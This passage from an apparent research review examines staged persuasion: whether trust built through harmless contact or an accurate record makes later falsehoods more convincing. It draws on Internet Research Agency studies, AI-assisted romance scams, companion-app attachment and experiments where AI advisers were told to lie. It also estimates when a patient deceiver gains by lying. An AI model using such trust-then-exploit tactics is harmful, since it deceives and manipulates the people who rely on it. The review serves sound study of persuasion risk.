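This explanation doesn't cover everyone. The effect came from heavy viewers, mainly the very young and the elderly, and the elderly had grown up long before Mediaset existed. They may have become attached to its channels, or they may have kept watching out of habit once the channels covered politics. Attachment would be close to the trust that staged persuasion relies on, while habit would only have given Berlusconi a larger audience.

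### Exposure to the Internet Research Agency

Two studies looked for changes in opinion among people who had come across the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts, and neither found a measurable effect.

Bail and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 Democratic and Republican Twitter users in late 2017 and checked which of them had interacted with the agency's accounts. At the time, the public did not know who ran these accounts. They found no evidence that these interactions had a substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour, according to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*. They suggested that the accounts had mostly reached people who were already polarised, so their views could not shift much further.

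Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed the same Americans more than once during the 2016 election campaign and linked their answers to their Twitter feeds. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts, and exposure was highest among people who strongly identified as Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

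These results make a large effect on the average Twitter user unlikely, but they can't rule out an effect on the few people who saw the most posts from the accounts. In a survey of 1,500 people, the most exposed 1% would be 15 people, and the average would barely move even if all 15 changed their minds. Staged persuasion should work best on these people, because they have had the most contact with the accounts.

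Neither study randomly assigned exposure, so the researchers adjusted for differences between people who saw the agency's tweets and people who did not. They also looked at contact with the agency's accounts in general, but did not test whether people who had first followed an account for harmless content reacted differently to its political posts. Both studies covered Twitter, while Army of Jesus and most of the agency's other large harmless accounts were on Instagram.

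*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays* also mentions a working paper that did find changes: Twitter users whom the agency's automated accounts had contacted directly later tweeted at a different rate and in a different tone. The working paper describes the link as a correlation, and people can change how they tweet without changing their opinions. Still, direct contact is closer to a personal relationship than a tweet in a crowded feed is, so studying it may be a better way to look for an effect of trust.

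### Why repeated exposure is hard to study

Political scientists have struggled to show how persuasion builds up over time, even with ordinary news. Baum and colleagues ran three experiments on this, using articles and videos from two American channels, Fox News, which leans right, and MSNBC, which leans left.

The first experiment, in November 2017, was about legalising marijuana and had three surveys a week apart. In each of the first two, participants read an article for legalisation from MSNBC, an article against it from Fox News, or an article about grocery shopping. Some participants chose their article, and the rest were randomly assigned one. A single Fox News article immediately shifted views by about 0.13 SD, and the difference was about 0.21 SD two weeks later. The MSNBC article had no clear effect.

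The other two experiments, in 2021, were about breaking up large technology companies. People who had watched an MSNBC video wanted to break up 0.49 more companies on average than people who had watched a cooking video. A week later, almost half of that difference remained (0.23 companies). Several other effects shrank too much to be distinguished from zero. Overall, one article or video can influence people for at least a week, but not reliably.

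Baum and colleagues also wanted to learn whether two articles persuade people more than one. Participants could read one of three articles in each of two weeks, which made nine combinations, and no combination had more than 148 people who were randomly assigned both articles. The results were so imprecise that two Fox News articles could have had almost six times the effect of one, or a large effect in the opposite direction. They calculated that a simpler version of the experiment would need more than 12,000 people even if the second article worked as well as the first.

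Testing whether a first article adds to the effect of a second is difficult because researchers have to measure the effect of both together and the effect of one alone, then compare them. The difference is often smaller than either effect, and it carries the uncertainty of both measurements.

Chmel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing about 60 videos with none. This let them detect the total effect of following a set of creators, but not how any one video changed the effect of the next, which is what staged persuasion depends on. If months of harmless posts raised the effect of a political post from 0.10 SD to 0.13 SD, researchers would have to detect a difference of 0.03 SD, about a quarter of the margin of error in the creators experiment's comparison of its two progressive groups, even though each group had hundreds of people.

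## Can an AI system form a relationship with someone and then use it?

AI systems can form relationships that people value. In one small experiment, after a week of friendly messages, people were more willing to do a favour for an AI partner than for a human one. Researchers have not yet shown that the relationship was the reason. Both partners asked for the favour only at the end of the week, so nobody knows how many people would have agreed on the first day. Much larger trials have measured how attached people become to an AI system, but have not reported whether anyone could exploit that attachment.

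### Romance-baiting scams

Fraud offers the clearest examples of persuading one person in stages. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks or months becoming someone's friend or partner and then talks them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside these operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 had been low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to send the messages. The other 30 included team leaders, managers and money launderers.

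The scam has three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the first, workers contact large numbers of people and drop those who have little money or seem suspicious. In the second, they message the remaining people every day, share an invented life story and show an interest in theirs. Once a victim trusts the invented person, senior staff take over for the third stage and steer the victim to a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform.

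In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. The 87% figure comes from that division alone, but insiders consistently described the same handover from low-level workers to senior staff. Most of the labour therefore goes into conversations that bring in no money until the last stage.

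The criminals clearly plan this sequence, because insiders described playbooks, quotas and training in how to make a victim feel cared for.

The scam builds trust first through daily messages, which make the victim like the invented person, and then through the fake platform, which supplies a track record. Victims see small gains at first and can often withdraw real money. In the coin game, an honest start was an advantage when the receiver could check the early reports and the stakes rose later. Both conditions hold here, since a victim can check that $200 has arrived in a bank account but can't check a balance of $200,000 on a website the criminals control. Because the scam combines affection with withdrawals, its success doesn't show how much each contributed.

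It also doesn't show how an average person would respond, because the workers have already dropped most of the people who would refuse. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes a trafficked Indian man, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. He targeted some 50,000 people in a month and typically chatted with more than 100 at a time. His supervisors gave him four days to make each victim fall in love. With 100 conversations at a time, each lasting four days, he could have finished about 750 in a month, so most of the 50,000 probably received little more than an opening message.

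Four days is much shorter than the weeks or months that Gressel and colleagues describe. Criminals have a financial reason to find the shortest harmless phase that works, but operations seem to have settled on very different lengths.

### How much of the work AI does

Koorimannil used software built on American companies' AI models. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies. None of the insiders described an AI system that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. They said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were cheaper than the models.

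That may no longer be true. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) measured the cost of AI-run romance scams in a simulated online environment. The most advanced models' safeguards held up, and very small models weren't capable enough to run a scam independently. But medium-sized open-source models could do the work for over 90% less than human labour costs. The simulation can't establish whether real victims would fall for the messages.

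Real operations have started to automate more of the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The network used both an automated chatbot and prompts that staff typed into ChatGPT. The operators pressured the men to complete tasks that required large payments, according to *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026).

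Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps. More than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people on the apps, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. That is about five people per persona, which could have allowed long relationships, but the totals don't show how long anyone stayed in touch.

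Gressel and colleagues expect criminals to automate the first two stages and leave the third to people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. If so, the AI system would form the relationship and a person would exploit it. The victim might not notice the change, since the messages would still come from the same invented friend.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could win people's trust and then get them to do something. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its wider networks, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI system.

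Both partners followed the same general plan, which the researchers based on scam playbooks but kept platonic. The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training. Volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. Afterwards, the volunteers rated both partners on standard questionnaires about trust and connection.

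Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more overall, and 46% installed the app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human partner. The clearest differences were in emotional trust and in how connected people felt. They also rated the AI partner as more reliable, but chance could explain that difference. This looks more like trust based on liking than on a track record. Several volunteers praised the AI partner as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

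With 22 people, the percentages correspond to about ten and four installations. Gressel and colleagues describe the difference as significant, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if everyone who installed an app for the human partner also installed one for the AI partner, and about 18% of the time if nobody installed both.

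The partners also recommended different apps for different reasons. The human partner suggested a puzzle game and the AI partner suggested a productivity tool, which some volunteers may have found more useful. Swapping the apps for half the volunteers would have separated the appeal of the app from the appeal of the partner.

More importantly, nobody received the request on the first day, so the study can't show how much the week of messages increased compliance. The increase would be only 6 percentage points if 40% of these volunteers would have installed a free app for a polite stranger, but 41 points if only 5% would have. The human partner's 18% doesn't answer this question, because those volunteers had also been in contact with that partner for a week. It does suggest that a week of planned friendliness doesn't guarantee much compliance.

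The study required daily contact, so its result is hard to apply to real scams, where most people stop replying early. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. On the other hand, the human partners were less experienced than real scammers, and real victims may be lonelier or less familiar with technology than people at a university. Gressel and colleagues also note that seven days is short compared with scams that run for months.

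The result may also depend on the deception. Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026) found in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that the AI system had this advantage only when the researchers labelled it as human. The AI partner might therefore have won less trust if the volunteers had known it was a chatbot. Some volunteers had briefly suspected the truth. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI system, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, although hindsight probably made that easier.

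### Turning warmth up and down

Most people who talk to a chatbot know it is an AI, and some still grow attached to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied how this happens in two trials with 3,534 UK adults in total (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). In one trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

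Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how strongly the AI system sought a relationship without changing much else. They adjusted the model's internal calculations instead of giving it instructions such as "be friendly", which a user can undo by asking the system to behave differently. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers while it works out what to write next. The researchers used thousands of pairs of answers, one warm and one cool, to find a pattern of numbers that made the warm answers more likely. Adding this pattern while the model ran made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them cooler.

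A multiplier controlled the model's warmth. The trials used five settings, from −1 (cool and formal) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (very warm). At the warm settings, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at +0.28.

The warmer model was also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. At settings slightly more extreme than those in the trials, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coolest setting to 89% at the warmest. People who talked to the warm versions therefore probably got more agreement as well as more affection, and the trials can't fully separate the effects of the two.

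Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a warmth setting. They also randomised whether people talked about their own lives and feelings or about British policy, and whether the model received summaries of earlier conversations.

### What four weeks changed

The warm versions lost much of their appeal over the month, while some signs of attachment grew. The table shows how many points higher the warm versions scored than the cool ones, on scales from 0 to 100. The first row compares the first and twentieth conversations in the four-week trial. The other rows compare that trial with the single-session trial, whose participants answered a month after their conversation.

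| Lead of warm AI over cool AI | One conversation | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found it | 11 | 4 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 1 (not significant) | 6 |
| Belief that AI systems are conscious | 1 (not significant) | 5 |

People became less engaged by the warm versions and more engaged by the cool ones. But their sadness at finishing a conversation grew each week, and it grew faster among those with a warm version. Much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may have been partly a reaction to the study ending.

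People who used a warm version of the AI system felt more connected and better understood than those who used a cool one. Both feelings declined over the four weeks in every group, and fastest with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to enjoy the AI system less but grew sadder about parting from it.

Reliance on the AI system, which included acting on its advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, was about 3 points higher with the warm versions. The topic mattered more than the warmth. In the first week, reliance was 7 points higher among people who discussed their own lives than among people who discussed policy, and by the fourth week the gap had grown to 10 points.

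Appeal and attachment were highest at a moderate warmth setting, around +0.5, and lower at +1. Giving the model summaries of past conversations had no effect on how appealing people found it, although they could easily tell it remembered them. They also thought warm versions without this memory knew them better than cool versions did. An operator might therefore not need detailed files on each person to make an AI system seem attentive.

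At the end, participants could leave immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI system. After four weeks, 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it once, which implies that about 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. The warmth setting affected the choice only after repeated contact. But even people with the coolest version said goodbye fairly often, so the choice isn't a simple measure of affection. Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, so differences between the trials are weaker evidence than differences between warmth settings.

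These results affect when a persuader should switch from harmless content to persuasion. If people agree with an AI system because they enjoy talking to it, a warm system would lose much of its advantage by waiting four weeks, but if they agree because they don't want to lose it, waiting could help. The trials can't show which explanation is closer to the truth, because someone can be sad to lose a chatbot without believing what it says about an election.

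### Using attachment to keep people

Some companion apps already use people's attachment to keep them from leaving. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) draws on interviews with people who use AI companions. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another participant's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion replied that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her.

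*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests why such messages might work. An app that simulates distress appeals to the user's wish to look after someone as well as their need for company. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and seeming to abandon someone who needs help.

Somebody uses this relationship, but it isn't quite staged persuasion. From the first day, the company wants people to keep talking to the companion, so there may be no harmless phase followed by a switch. An app that began to recommend products or candidates after months of companionship would be closer to staged persuasion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, mentions a companion app whose chatbot sometimes sold services to users who had formed romantic attachments to it, or collected their personal data.

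The overview suggests that the same advice may carry more emotional weight coming from a trusted companion than from an impersonal tool. That is plausible, but the companionship studies it reviews are observational. People who seek out an AI companion may already be lonelier than others, and their loneliness could explain both the attachment and any greater willingness to follow advice.

### Attempts to study both together

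Researchers have mostly measured relationships and persuasion separately. Gausen's (2025) talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, treats deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities. Staged persuasion combines them, and strong results on each don't show how well they work together. The seven-day study measured compliance but didn't isolate the effect of building trust, and the published results from Kirk and colleagues cover attachment but not later persuasion.

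Several studies from 2026 come closer to linking the forming of a relationship with its later use. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people who talked to a sycophantic AI system for three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Someone who wanted to mislead them would have had regular opportunities, but the published findings cover advice-seeking and satisfaction and don't include an attempt to exploit the relationship.

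In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) gave a companion chatbot called Day a hidden goal for each conversation. Over a month, 22 adults talked to Day, and the researchers revealed the goals only at the end. Some participants felt empowered by knowing, while others were disenchanted and felt they had been manipulated. The second reaction resembles Friestad and Wright's "change of meaning". But Day's goals concerned how to steer the conversation, and the study measured how much control people felt they had, not whether they changed their minds.

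A Google DeepMind trial comes closer to testing whether people accept bad suggestions from an AI system they have come to know. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 992 people who discussed relationship problems with an AI system on five consecutive days. The system remembered earlier conversations with one group, had survey-based profiles of another, and had no personal information about a third.

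As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the system, rated it as more competent and became more inclined to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to closeness, which agrees with what Kirk and colleagues found about memory and appeal. Timing could explain the apparent conflict between this growing closeness and the decline in feeling understood in the UK trials. Kirk and colleagues asked about attachment only at the end of each week, so their surveys would have missed any rise during the first few days.

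On the last day, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a task in which the AI system suggested alternative uses for a household item. Some of the suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Participants whose system remembered them did not accept more of the impossible suggestions than the other participants. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and could be due to chance.

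The task tested the effect of personalisation. It doesn't show whether five days of contact affected people's judgement, because everyone in the trial had those five days and nobody did the task with an unfamiliar system. People also had to judge whether an object could do something, which they could work out for themselves. They would have less evidence for judging a false claim about a distant event.

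The most relevant data may come from the UK trials. Each week, participants discussed moral dilemmas in one persuasion task and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity in another. Kirk and colleagues reserved the results for a separate paper. Participants who spent the rest of the week talking about their own lives went through something close to repeated rounds of staged persuasion, with the system's level of warmth assigned at random. The results could show whether a warmer system obtained larger donations and whether its advantage grew over the weeks. They would be less informative about a system that first tries to persuade someone after a long harmless phase, because the persuasion tasks took place every week, and by the fourth week participants would have had several chances to notice what the system was asking for.

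## Does an AI adviser's good record make its later falsehoods more convincing?

An AI adviser's good record can make its later falsehoods more convincing, but only if people find out that its earlier advice was right. Without that feedback, an adviser that has always been wrong persuades people about as well as one that has always been right. People also trust unfamiliar AI advisers so readily that a good record may add little to that trust.

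The main evidence comes from four experiments by Jones and colleagues. An AI system gave people honest or dishonest advice in several short conversations, then argued against one of their answers. This is a form of staged persuasion in which accurate advice is used to build trust, all in a single sitting.

### Four conversations and a test

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. For each answer, they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The questions were so hard that participants got only about half right, no better than guessing.

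Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor". In the first experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer, to lie if that helped, and to build rapport. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might sometimes be wrong.

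The first four conversations established the adviser's record. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an adviser that argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. They chose four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. Whatever its record, the adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice.

In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. In the first experiment, participants felt unsure of this answer and were right about half the time, so about half of the advisers were arguing for something false. Jones and colleagues measured how many people switched to the adviser's answer and how far their confidence moved towards it.

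### One student's path

A student given some of the real questions might be sure, correctly, that if a sourdough starter doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10, the jar was half full on day 9. The student might also be right that someone driving a mile to buy a lottery ticket is more likely to die on the way than to win. But the student might wrongly feel sure that moving a rock from a floating canoe into the swimming pool raises the water level, and that a helium balloon in a car drifts backwards when the car accelerates.

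An adviser that is always right agrees with the student about the starter and the lottery and disagrees about the rock and the balloon. After each conversation, the screen shows the correct answer. The student has then seen the adviser answer all four questions correctly, including two where the student had been confident the adviser was wrong.

The last question is whether there are more legal arrangements of a chessboard or more atoms in the universe. The student correctly guesses atoms, but with only 20% confidence. The adviser argues for chess, perhaps by mentioning that possible chess games outnumber atoms, which is true, but the question is about arrangements. By the researchers' formula, someone this unsure would switch answers by chance 40% of the time.

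An adviser that was always wrong would have disagreed with the student's correct answers about the starter and the lottery and agreed with the student's mistakes about the rock and the balloon. The screen would have shown four errors. If the screen had not shown whether the adviser was right, the student would have known only that it agreed twice and disagreed twice, as the honest adviser did.

### When people saw the answers

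The first experiment had 123 students, all of whom saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of students, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had never been right persuaded 61%. Students' confidence moved towards the adviser's answer by 48, 30 and 19 points respectively.

The always-right adviser did significantly better than the never-right one on both measures. It clearly beat the half-right adviser on confidence, but on the other measure the gap between 95% and 80% could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The half-right and never-right advisers did not differ significantly on either measure.

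When the last claim was false, the always-right adviser succeeded 96% of the time and the half-right one 71%. These figures are the closest evidence on whether a good record makes a later lie more convincing, but they come from only 24 and 21 people. Jones and colleagues tested each figure against chance but not against the other.

The never-right adviser's 61% is also surprising, because these people had just seen it get four questions wrong. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and by the fourth conversation it won only 35% of the arguments in which it disagreed with them. It recovered on the last question, probably because people had so little confidence in their own answer. Knowing that an adviser is unreliable seems to protect people less when they have no better source to rely on.

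People were also poor at working out why the adviser was wrong. Those whose adviser was never right thought it was about as likely to have made errors as to have been instructed to mislead them. A user who catches an AI system in a falsehood might therefore assume it was an honest mistake, and reputation models suggest that this kind of doubt helps a liar continue deceiving people.

### When nobody showed them the answers

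The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but left out the correct answers. The adviser's record no longer mattered. About nine in ten students switched, whether the adviser had been right always, half the time or never.

With success rates that high, a good record could hardly raise them. The third experiment avoided this problem by making the last question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their confidence in those answers averaged 95%, and the adviser always argued for the false answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. Instead of a conversation, some students got a one-line hint stating which answer was correct.

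| Share who adopted the adviser's last answer | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: conversation, answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: conversation, no answers shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, answers shown | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, no answers shown | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: hint, answers shown | 25% | – | 6% |
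| Experiment 3: hint, no answers shown | 19% | – | 16% |

The always-right adviser talked two-thirds of the people who saw the answers out of a correct belief they had been almost certain of. Among people who didn't see the answers, the never-right adviser did slightly better than the always-right one, though this difference could easily be chance. Only 97 people had a conversation without seeing the answers, so the experiment could have missed an advantage of up to about 10 points for the adviser with the good record.

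People resisted false claims more than true ones. In the early conversations of the second experiment, they gave in to the always-right adviser in 83% of disagreements and to the never-right one in 53%. But this resistance didn't carry over to the last question, so they seem to have rejected particular claims without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

Experiments with simpler advisers help to explain how people decide which advisers to trust. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) had people judge which of two boxes contained more dots and then hear a virtual adviser's opinion. People could tell better advisers from worse ones without seeing the correct answers. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people use their own confidence in place of the correct answers, so they trust an adviser less when it contradicts an answer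 they are sure of.

This method works only if people are usually right when they feel sure. Jones and colleagues picked questions so that participants were wrong about half of the things they felt sure of, and every adviser agreed with them equally often. Participants therefore could not use this method to work out which adviser to trust.

Outside the laboratory, a persuader can agree with people as often as it likes. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), people tried two advisers and then chose between them. On questions about historical dates, people who had not seen the correct answers chose the adviser that agreed with them more often 63% of the time, while people who had seen the answers showed no clear preference. When one adviser was accurate and the other agreeable, people who had seen the answers chose the accurate one 83% of the time, and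 the others split almost evenly.

Jaquiery and Yeung measured whose advice people wanted, not how far that advice later persuaded them. Still, their results suggest that an operator whose claims nobody can check might gain more from months of agreeing with an audience than from months of being accurate. Jones and colleagues deliberately kept agreement equal, so their null results don't count against this.

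### A record without a relationship

The hints help separate the effect of a good record from the effect of getting to know an adviser. A one-line hint has no warmth and contains no argument, but people who saw the answers followed good hints more than bad ones. Conversations were more persuasive overall, at 42% compared with 17% for hints.

The adviser's record made a difference of 46 points in conversation and 19 points with hints, but few people followed hints at all, so there was less room for a difference there. The main statistical test, which compares odds instead of points, found no sign that the record mattered more in conversation. The confidence ratings showed a larger effect in conversation, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

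Jones and colleagues therefore think that people may treat a proven AI adviser much like any other signal that has been right before, such as a barometer. On that view, the adviser's skill at arguing is a separate source of influence. An operator who wanted to use this kind of trust would need accurate answers and a way for people to confirm them, but not a charming persona.

Liking may still have played some part. Across the four experiments, AI systems that flattered people in their first message were more likely to persuade them. But the experiments did not assign flattery at random, so the systems may have flattered people who were already inclined to agree.

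### Starting from high trust

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. The decision-makers were 263 American adults recruited online. The AI adviser was GPT-5, and the human advisers were other participants who got the same instructions to persuade. Everyone saw the correct answers, and the adviser had been right either always or half the time. People were about as confident on the last question as on the earlier ones, which made it easier to compare the beginning with the end.

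On the last question, the AI system persuaded 90% of people when its record was perfect and 55% when it was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues had planned to measure the benefit of a good record by comparing the last conversation with the first, when participants knew nothing about the adviser. In the first conversation, the AI system persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, so the rise to 90% in the last was not significant. They concluded that people start with high trust in AI systems and mostly lose it rather than gain more.

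However, the planned comparison was flawed because true answers are easier to defend, and advisers defended them in 80% of the first conversations but only about half of the last ones. Jones and colleagues therefore made a second comparison using only first conversations from the mixed group, in which advisers were randomly assigned a true or false answer to defend. This time the AI system's figure rose from 74% to 90%, while the human advisers' figure barely changed, from 50% to 51%. The rise for AI was just significant (p = 0.041), but another analysis, which used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the adviser was defending the truth, gave a weaker result (p = 0.098).

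The baseline affects how much more trust seems to fall after a mixed record than it rises after a perfect one. Measured from 83%, a perfect record raised trust by 7 points and a mixed record lowered it by 28. Measured from 74%, the fairer baseline, the rise was 16 points and the fall was 19.

The third experiment also suggests that a good record can make an adviser much more convincing when people are hard to persuade. The always-right adviser persuaded 38% of people who didn't see the answers and 67% of those who did. For the never-right adviser, the rate fell from 48% to 21%. People who saw the answers also learned that they had been wrong about things they felt sure of, so the 29-point gain may be partly due to a loss of confidence in themselves.

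*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that human advisers' reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain. People who already trust an AI system have little room to trust it more. *Authorship Drift* (2026) tracked people as they wrote with an AI system's help. Trust rose mainly among those who had started lower, at an average of 4 out of 7, while those whose trust stayed stable had started at about 6.

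The human advisers may have gained nothing from a good record because they argued badly. Their typical message had 56 characters, compared with 237 for the AI system, and they often made up facts even when they were arguing for something true. Participants recognised that the always-right human advisers had seldom been wrong, but rated them less reliable than the AI system with the same record. A professional con artist, who knows the subject and chooses which lie to tell, might benefit much more from a good record than these volunteers did.

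### Where the early trust comes from

The starting point may have been high because Jones and colleagues didn't pay people for correct answers, so they had nothing at stake. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what happens when mistakes cost money. They asked participants about obscure visual details in films and gave them advice from an AI system that was almost always wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

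In one of their five experiments, people without the AI system declined 32% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 2%. The researchers then offered other participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. With this incentive, people who had the AI system consulted it less often and got 16% of the questions right, compared with 11% without the incentive. But they still declined only 8% of the questions, while people with the same incentive and no AI system declined 41% and got 27% right. Small stakes therefore weaken this early trust but don't remove it.

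People may also trust a chatbot because of their experience with other chatbots. In the fourth experiment, 94% of those who talked to the AI system correctly judged that it was an AI, though nobody had told them. Any who had used ChatGPT for a year and mostly found it helpful had already been through something like a harmless phase with a different system. Jones and colleagues didn't test whether such trust carries over. If it does, a newly launched chatbot could benefit from the good record of other companies' products.

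### What patience is worth

A persuader whom people already trust has less reason to spend time on harmless conversation first. The third experiment gives a rough estimate of the trade-off when people can check the answers. The never-right adviser won 61% of its disagreements in the first conversation, 42% in the fourth and 21% on the last question. If it argued in every conversation for a falsehood that the person disbelieved, it would convince each person of about two falsehoods on average in the first four conversations and have a 21% chance of convincing them of the fifth.

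An adviser that told the truth four times and then lied would have a 67% chance of convincing people of its one falsehood. This would benefit the deceiver only if that falsehood were worth more than about four times as much as each one it could have told earlier. The estimate is crude, since people's answers to the last question were harder to change than their answers to the others, but it shows how much a patient deceiver gives up even under good conditions.

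Judging by these results, an honest phase doesn't help a persuader if people can't check the answers. In the second experiment, the adviser that was never right argued for four falsehoods and still convinced 89% of people of its fifth answer. A persuader in that position could pursue its real aim from the start, unless early falsehoods would draw attention from moderators or journalists.

### From puzzles to politics

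Voters rarely get the kind of feedback that makes an honest record valuable. Jones and colleagues' participants learned the correct answer within moments and had no reason to doubt it. A voter who asks whether a tax cut will create jobs may wait years for the result, and economists may then disagree about the cause. Reports from friends or fact-checkers fall somewhere between the two conditions in these experiments, and the voter may not trust them.

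The experiments also don't show whether a good record on checkable facts, such as road closures, would make an adviser's political claims more convincing. Their early and late questions were of the same kind, so people had an obvious reason to consult an adviser about chessboards after it had been right about canoes. Its record may matter much less on immigration, where people care about values as well as facts.

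People may also judge a political adviser by which party it seems to favour. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that short messages suggesting that ChatGPT favoured the other party made it 28% less successful at correcting people's beliefs. A chatbot that people had come to trust for its good tax advice could lose some of that trust as soon as its political answers seemed partisan.

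Strong opinions might also offer some protection. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that AI advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 points over those arguing for falsehoods when people were 90% confident in their own answer. The advantage was about 1 point when people were 50% confident. People would therefore probably resist a false claim about an unfamiliar local candidate less than one about a president.

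These results are harder to extend to weeks of use, because each record consisted of four short conversations in one session and the researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards. Someone who has received hundreds of good answers has much more evidence that a system is reliable, but may also have stopped checking the answers, and so would be slower to notice when the advice changed. AI systems are also changing. In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5 sometimes dropped a false answer and agreed that the participant was right, whereas GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations.

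## Do weeks of quiet steering change minds more than one open argument?

In a large trial from November 2026, one open conversation with a chatbot changed people's views about ten times as much as eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped its arguments into ordinary use. The covert chatbot argued only when the subject came up, so the result depends on both how often that happened and how convincing the arguments were. The trial didn't test a covert chatbot that starts out harmless and starts persuading later.

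### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides the broadest baseline. In its experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's views by about 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale.

Part of that effect came from conversation itself. GPT-4o moved people about 10 points when it talked with them and about 7 when they only read a 200-word message it had written. Of the strategies the researchers gave the models, presenting a lot of facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could.

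One strategy, deep canvassing, resembles a very short harmless phase because the model is instructed to draw out and listen to people's views before it argues. It did significantly worse than the basic instruction, perhaps because listening used up turns the model could have spent on arguments. Information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only about 0.4 points. Learning about someone during a harmless phase may therefore help a persuader little, at least on political issues.

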